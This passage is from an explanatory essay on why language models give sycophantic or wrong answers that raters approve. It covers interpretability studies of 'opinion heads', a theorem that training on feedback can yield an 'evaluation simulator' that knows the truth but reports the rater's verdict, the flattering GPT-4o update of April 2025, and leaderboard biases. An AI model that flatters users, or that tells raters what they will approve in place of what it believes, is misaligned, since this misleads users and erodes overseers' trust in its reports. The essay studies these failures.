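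A clear internal sign of error would have supported the strong form, but this probe did not find one. A better probe might, so the result does not settle which explanation is right.

### From reading information to changing it

Even a successful probe may decode information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe might tell from a model's activations whether a question began with a capital letter, although this has no effect on the answer. Activations could similarly contain traces of the right answer that play no part in choosing the output. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

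In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for features linked to flattering responses inside Llama 3.1 8B. They had a model rewrite neutral replies in steps, three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. They then used a program that breaks Llama's activations down into 65,536 features, and kept those that grew steadily as the replies became more sycophantic. Setting such features to zero, or pushing them in the opposite direction, made the model's replies less sycophantic, which is evidence that the features affect behaviour. But the researchers measured sycophancy by qualities such as validation and indirectness, so the result does not show that the model contained a right answer that it didn't give.

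Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied cases with a right answer to give up. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering, and put each one through four screens:

- Without an opinion in the prompt, the model prefers the right option.
- If the researchers swap the letters of the right option and a wrong one, the model's preference follows the content. This has to hold for each of the three wrong options.
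- The same holds if they swap the texts and leave the letters in place.
- With at least one of the wrong options, a statement such as "I believe the answer is (B)" makes the model prefer that option to the right one.

The screens use the model's probabilities directly, so a question cannot pass because of a lucky sample. They also exclude questions that a model gets right only because it tends to choose a certain letter. But a model with a consistent but arbitrary preference among the four texts would still be right one time in four. The screens therefore come close to measuring what the model believes, and for most of these questions that belief is probably also knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32.8% of the questions that passed the first three screens also passed the fourth.

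The researchers then used *patching*. They ran the model on the prompt without the opinion and saved its activations. Next they ran it on the prompt with the opinion, replaced the activations in one place with the saved ones, and checked whether the right answer came back. The size of the effect is

recovery = (d after patching − d with opinion) / (d without opinion − d with opinion),

where d is the log-odds of the right answer against the user's answer. Suppose d is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching. Recovery is then 3/6, so patching has undone half of the opinion's effect.

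A place in the model could matter because it carries the opinion or because it helps look up any answer. To tell these apart, the researchers also patched a version of the prompt that left out the opinion and swapped the letters of two options. In that version, the model has a legitimate reason to change its answer, because the correct option has a different letter.

Llama's layers are numbered from 0 to 31. Information about the opinion reached the end of the prompt at around layer 12, and the model did not look up an answer until layer 17. *Attention heads* are the components within each layer that move information from one token to another. Chen and colleagues found a small group of heads before layer 17 that affected the answer when the prompt contained an opinion but had little effect when only the letters changed. They call these *opinion heads*.

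Before any intervention, the model sided with the user on all the selected questions. When the researchers replaced the output of four opinion heads with their output from the run without the opinion, the share fell to 13.5%. They also tried *ablation*, setting a head's output to zero. Ablating a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the user gave a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points when the user gave none. In Mistral and Gemma, the effect was spread over more heads.

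These interventions address the objection about unused information, at least for the opinion. The heads carry the opinion, and removing it mostly restores the right answer, so missing knowledge cannot explain most of these errors.

The heads that look up the answer encoded the correct option when the user gave no opinion, and the user's wrong option when the user gave one. The opinion thus seems to redirect the search for an answer before the model has finished it. The results do not show that the model retrieves the right answer and then overrules it. The opinion heads seem to carry mostly a pointer to the user's option, rather than the answer itself. When the researchers moved a head's output into an unrelated question, output from an opinion head increased the likelihood of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as output from a lookup head.

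Objecting without proposing an alternative works differently. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", just four of Llama's ten most influential early heads were the same as before. Several of the others encoded the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they suppress it. This looks more like overruling a known answer. However, the model had written that answer earlier in the conversation, so the heads may have been reading it from there.

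Yao and colleagues had found that just mentioning an option's letter shifts answers toward it, so the opinion heads might be responding only to the letter and not to the opinion. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the user describe the wrong answer without naming it, for instance by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same, so these heads do more than copy a letter. A further control that describes hydrogen without endorsing it would help separate the effect of the user's support for an answer from the effect of mentioning it.

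### Where the opinion heads come from

Chen and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with its pretrained base model to find out whether later training had created the opinion heads. The base model had not learned to treat "I" as a user, so they replaced the opinion with a plain statement of the wrong answer for both models.

Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base and instruction-tuned models, so part of the mechanism existed before later training. The instruction-tuned model's ten strongest early heads had an average recovery of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The heads that look up answers barely changed (0.118 against 0.117). Chen and colleagues conclude that later training amplified the heads that carry an opinion.

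The doubling probably overstates the change, because choosing the heads that are strongest after training favours those that happened to grow. Across all the early heads, the fitted slope was 1.33, so an extra 0.10 of recovery in the base model corresponds to about 0.13 in the later one. Recovery is also a share of each model's own shift, so a higher value does not by itself mean that the model gives way more often.

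The later training included both instruction tuning and preference training, and the comparison does not separate their effects. Repeating the tracing on a model with published versions from each stage, such as Tülu 3, could show when the opinion heads grow. The study is stronger evidence that the model had the right answer available than that ratings taught it to give a different one.

### Why feedback alone can't guarantee honesty

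If models can hold answers they do not give, developers might try to train them to report those answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means training a capable AI to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this problem in 2021, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses it.

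Much like the MASK benchmark, Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable, even if it is false. Developers usually can't see an AI's beliefs, so they reward answers they judge to be true and hope this makes the AI honest.

AIs with different habits may earn the same reward. Suppose developers train an AI to say whether programs are correct, and an engineer's verdicts determine the reward. If the engineer is right about every training program, an AI that reports whether the program is correct earns full reward, and so does an AI that predicts what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call the second AI an *evaluation simulator*. The two AIs give different answers only on a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, and the training set contains no such program.

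They prove two results about this situation:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn to predict them, every fully capable AI becomes an evaluation simulator. "Fully capable" here means that it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

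The second result assumes that training does not favor any AI over another that does equally well on the training situations. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, that the AI is not mistaken about what it observes, and that every question is only about the value of a variable. The reward can depend only on what the developers observe.

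An evaluation simulator that knows the truth but gives the rater's verdict is a pure case of the strong form of the approval reading. The first result shows why predictable rater errors are dangerous, because an ideal learner would reproduce them even when it knew better. But current assistants are far from ideal learners. They may not have learned how raters err, and on many questions they do not know the truth. The theorem does not show how many of their wrong answers arise this way.

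The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty under these assumptions, not that honest models are impossible or even unlikely. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and reporting the truth might be easier to learn than predicting an evaluator's mistakes, or harder. If those mistakes are random and no model can predict them, honesty may still be the best policy. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback that draws on a model's internal workings, which their theorem does not cover.

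Probes could provide such feedback, but training a probe on raters' verdicts leads to the same ambiguity. If the raters were right about every training example, the probe may have learned to detect either correct answers or answers that raters would approve. Gekhman and colleagues could avoid this problem because a database contained the right answers to their questions. For work that people cannot easily check, researchers would have to test the probe on answers that raters approved but experts later found to be wrong.

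## What deployed assistants show

Most of the experiments so far used small models or artificial tasks. Commercial assistants are larger, and their developers train them partly on feedback from real users. A new release allows a rough before-and-after comparison, but developers usually change several things at once. They also publish little about the changes, though one release is unusually well documented because it went wrong.

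### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

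OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

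An invented example shows how this can happen even if no signal is new or faulty. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above agreement, and user feedback scores agreement 2 points above a correction. If the signals are weighted 80% and 20%, the correction leads by 0.4 points. Changing the weights to 60% and 40% puts agreement ahead by 0.2 points, and training starts to favor it.

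OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. They then gave different versions to different groups of users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

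The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched HH because users had liked it in an A/B test. That test was a poor check on the new reward signal, since both relied on users' approval. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* similarly argues that A/B tests and thumbs ratings both favour sycophancy.

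Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and says this removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify this version as GG, from late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

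### What the episode shows about the two readings

Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the change. The update came about a month after GG, and OpenAI had shortlisted it for its high scores on intelligence tests. The new system prompt also reduced the flattery overnight without any retraining, so the model could answer in a more balanced way.

The weak form of the approval reading explains the episode better. OpenAI gave users' approval more influence over training, and the model produced more of the kind of answers that users in the test liked. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It has not published a comparison with a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating HH reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to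 conversations users liked.

Approval also affected which version OpenAI released. Choosing the best-liked of several candidates favours pleasing answers even if none of them was trained on ratings, much as best-of-N selection does when choosing among individual answers. The episode therefore can't show how much of the flattery came from the reward and how much from the choice to release HH.

OpenAI's update is weaker evidence about wrong answers. People complained mainly about praise and validation, and there is no trusted standard for judging whether a business idea such as a cereal cafe has potential. OpenAI published no error rates for the versions before and after the update, so the gap is unknown for both. The strong form requires a question that the model answered correctly before the update and wrongly, but more pleasingly, afterwards, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives an example.

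Users' approval of HH was also inconsistent. Those in the A/B test liked it, but many vocal users hated it within days of its release. The two groups may have been different people, or users may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many answers. OpenAI seems to favour the second explanation, since it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Feedback from the person who asked

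The thumbs signal came from the users who wrote the prompts. Hired annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they have less reason to care whether an answer agrees with the asker. Their employer can also give them instructions and time to check. But users know things that annotators don't, such as whether the suggested code ran. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

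Users who hold a false belief may reward an answer that shares it, as Shapira and colleagues conjectured. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, summarise some evidence that people judge agreeable models generously. Participants in that research trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that users do not always want more agreement. The researchers asked 1,500 people to make a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how to forecast the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and most then discussed the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In one condition, the researchers also instructed the chatbot to make participants feel confident in their leaning.

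Without that instruction, the chatbots were already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. The instruction increased this to 59 points. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbots slightly lower, by 0.07 points out of 5 for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. On tasks with a right answer, talking to the ordinary chatbots, compared with no chat, made participants' decisions more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations.

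Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, training on user feedback would stop making a model more agreeable once it reached that level. The experiment is limited evidence for this, because bluntly instructing a model to be supportive differs from training it toward whatever users like. HH came from that kind of training, and users in the A/B test preferred it.

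### Older evidence that larger models do worse

If well-rated errors come from limits in what models know, they should become rarer on a fixed set of questions as models improve. The most direct test would have people rate successive models' answers to the same questions while experts check the answers for errors. Nobody appears to have published such a test for commercial assistants, so each available study covers only part of the question.

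Two older studies suggested that the problem might get worse as models advance. According to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues used automatically generated tests in 2022 and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined wrong answers whether or not the user had an opinion.

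Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They sorted answers into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*, which covers refusals and replies that don't answer the question. Larger and further-trained models gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, often giving plausible but wrong answers instead.

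When a model avoids fewer questions, the gap between its approval rate and its accuracy can widen even if raters become no easier to fool. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 40% of questions correctly, avoids 40% and gets 20% wrong. If raters approve 90% of correct answers, 45% of wrong ones and no avoidant ones, they approve 45% of all answers, so the gap is 5 points. If a later model gets 50% right, avoids 5% and gets 45% wrong, approval rises to about 65% and the gap to 15 points. Raters approve more than twice as many wrong answers from the later model, even though it knows more.

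In a separate part of the study, people judged whether models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. The rate of this error was low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Most participants were not experts. The published curves plot their mistakes against question difficulty, so they don't show whether newer models' errors were harder to spot.

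Preference training cannot be the whole cause of the shift from avoidance to error. The BLOOM models showed the same shift, although their later versions had instruction tuning but no training on ratings. Larger models also gave wrong answers more often than smaller ones among models that had no further training at all. Much of the avoidance in early models was rambling text, so a drop in avoidance did not always mean that models had become less cautious.

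The models in the main study date from 2020 to 2023, and none used tools or the long reasoning that is now common. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected similar failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such failures still occurred, but not how often.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Later studies do not show the steady increase in sycophancy that Perez and colleagues' result might suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 sycophancy has risen only slightly, and that rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136).

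*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared eight versions of Google's Gemini from three generations on 350 prompts, which included false premises, flawed logic, demands for praise and requests to approve of bad behaviour. An automatic judge scored sycophancy from 1 (none) to 5. Averaged over three kinds of system prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model from the oldest generation tested, scored 1.43. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.94, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the best of the newest generation, scored 1.42. More capable models were therefore not reliably less sycophantic.

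The same judge also scored how truthful each answer was. Sycophantic answers tended to be less truthful, and the rank correlation rose from 0.30 in the first generation to 0.50 in the third. Keough concludes that sycophancy now reduces accuracy more when it occurs. A correlation cannot establish that, because it measures how closely two rankings match, not how false the sycophantic answers are. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also the model with the best sycophancy score. A second judge from another company gave lower scores on average. The human check was weak because it had only five raters, including Keough and three family members.

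A short instruction to put truth before agreement lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16, although it gave the models no new facts. But many of the prompts asked for praise or approval, so the drop does not measure how many factual errors the instruction prevented.

The newest models are still often sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations with simulated users. Failure rates on the sycophancy tests ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed roughly half the tests or more. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced failures in every model, but it also made models more likely to withhold reassurance that the user deserved.

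The ranking of models depends on the test. Grok 4.6 did best on *FIGS*, but in Botas and colleagues' conversational test it leaned about twice as far toward users' beliefs as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Comparing one model's score on an old test with its successor's score on a new one is therefore a poor way to measure progress.

If ignorance caused most sycophancy, we would expect sycophancy to decline as models learned more, but these studies show no steady decline. However, most of them count agreement on questions that may have no right answer, and they don't measure whether people approve of the responses. A flat trend could also occur because better knowledge makes models less sycophantic while training on user feedback makes them more so.

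Developers also deliberately adjust how much their assistants validate users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and better at recognising users in distress. Some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new version was not connecting with users, and OpenAI later let customers choose a friendlier personality. Trends in validation across releases therefore partly reflect business decisions.

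Only the developers of assistants have access to some of the most relevant data. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Unlike most test results, these figures come from real use, but Anthropic was assessing its own product. Correctness is also especially hard to define in these subjects.

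### Adjusting leaderboards for style

Public leaderboards such as Arena's rank models by visitors' votes and compare many more models than any of these studies. Some also publish a ranking that adjusts for style. If formatting wins votes for weak answers, the adjusted ranking should better reflect what models can do.

The adjustment extends the reward-model formula from the first section. The probability that voters prefer answer A becomes

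1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γd)),

where r_A and r_B are now the ratings of the two models, d is the difference in some feature such as the amount of bold text, and γ is how strongly that feature goes with winning. With several features, the formula has one such term for each. The computer fits ratings and features together, so a model that wins mostly when its answers contain more bold text gets a lower rating.

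Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this to about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After adjusting for other formatting, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning. For two evenly matched models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. When length and language were also adjusted for, the increase in odds was 11%.

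Small effects like these can change a model's rank considerably when many models have similar ratings. The table shows examples from Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026. The last column is an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from many capability tests.

| Model | Rank from votes alone | Rank after style adjustment | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
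| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 | – |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 | 140.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 | 154.9 |

The wider comparison doesn't support interpreting GPT-5.3's rise as a correction of voters' mistakes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between votes and the Epoch index was 0.72 without adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation with each of the six other capability tests that had enough models, although all of these changes could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed ahead of the newer and more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro in both versions of the ranking.

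Voters may like formatting for its own sake, or more capable models may organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes part of what makes those answers good. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that telling these explanations apart would take an experiment that changes the presentation but keeps the content fixed.

*RSI Arena* (2026) found a similar pattern among ten models. Human ratings correlated with progress on capability tests at 0.73, and at 0.72 after the ratings were adjusted for style. Answer length alone correlated with the unadjusted ratings at 0.78, while results on AIME, a mathematics competition, barely correlated with them (0.10). With so few models, only correlations above about 0.65 are clearly distinguishable from chance.

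These correlations suggest that more capable models tend to win more votes, which fits the capability reading. They don't show how often voters approve wrong answers, because nobody checked individual answers for correctness. One model could win as many votes with persuasive errors as another does with correct answers.

Developers' choices can distort the rankings too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many model variants on Arena and published only the best, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. Like the choice of HH, this selects models for approval after training has finished.

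### Raters who become harder to please

Approval is also hard to compare over time because people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. Voters could choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad.

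For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023.

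Harder questions could have the same effect. Visitors to Arena may have asked harder questions over time, even though they cannot save their hardest work for the best model because the site chooses the models. This seems to explain little of the trend, which was still 1.63 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. But the data contain no prompt text, so they could not compare votes on identical questions.

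If raters become stricter, the gap between approval and correctness can shrink even when the models have not changed. Approval falls while correctness stays the same, which would look like the improvement that the capability reading predicts. We cannot tell from the votes whether raters are noticing more errors, which would lower the false positive rate, or demanding more from correct answers as well.

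Conversely, models can improve without a rise in approval. By August 2024, a typical model on Arena had an expected score of about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu show that unchanged models can serve as a reference for measuring shifts in voters' standards. When they estimated each month's shift from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average rise in rejections for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The same correction would make approval comparable across successive assistants, but the vote records contain no answers, so nobody can use them to check which approved answers were wrong.
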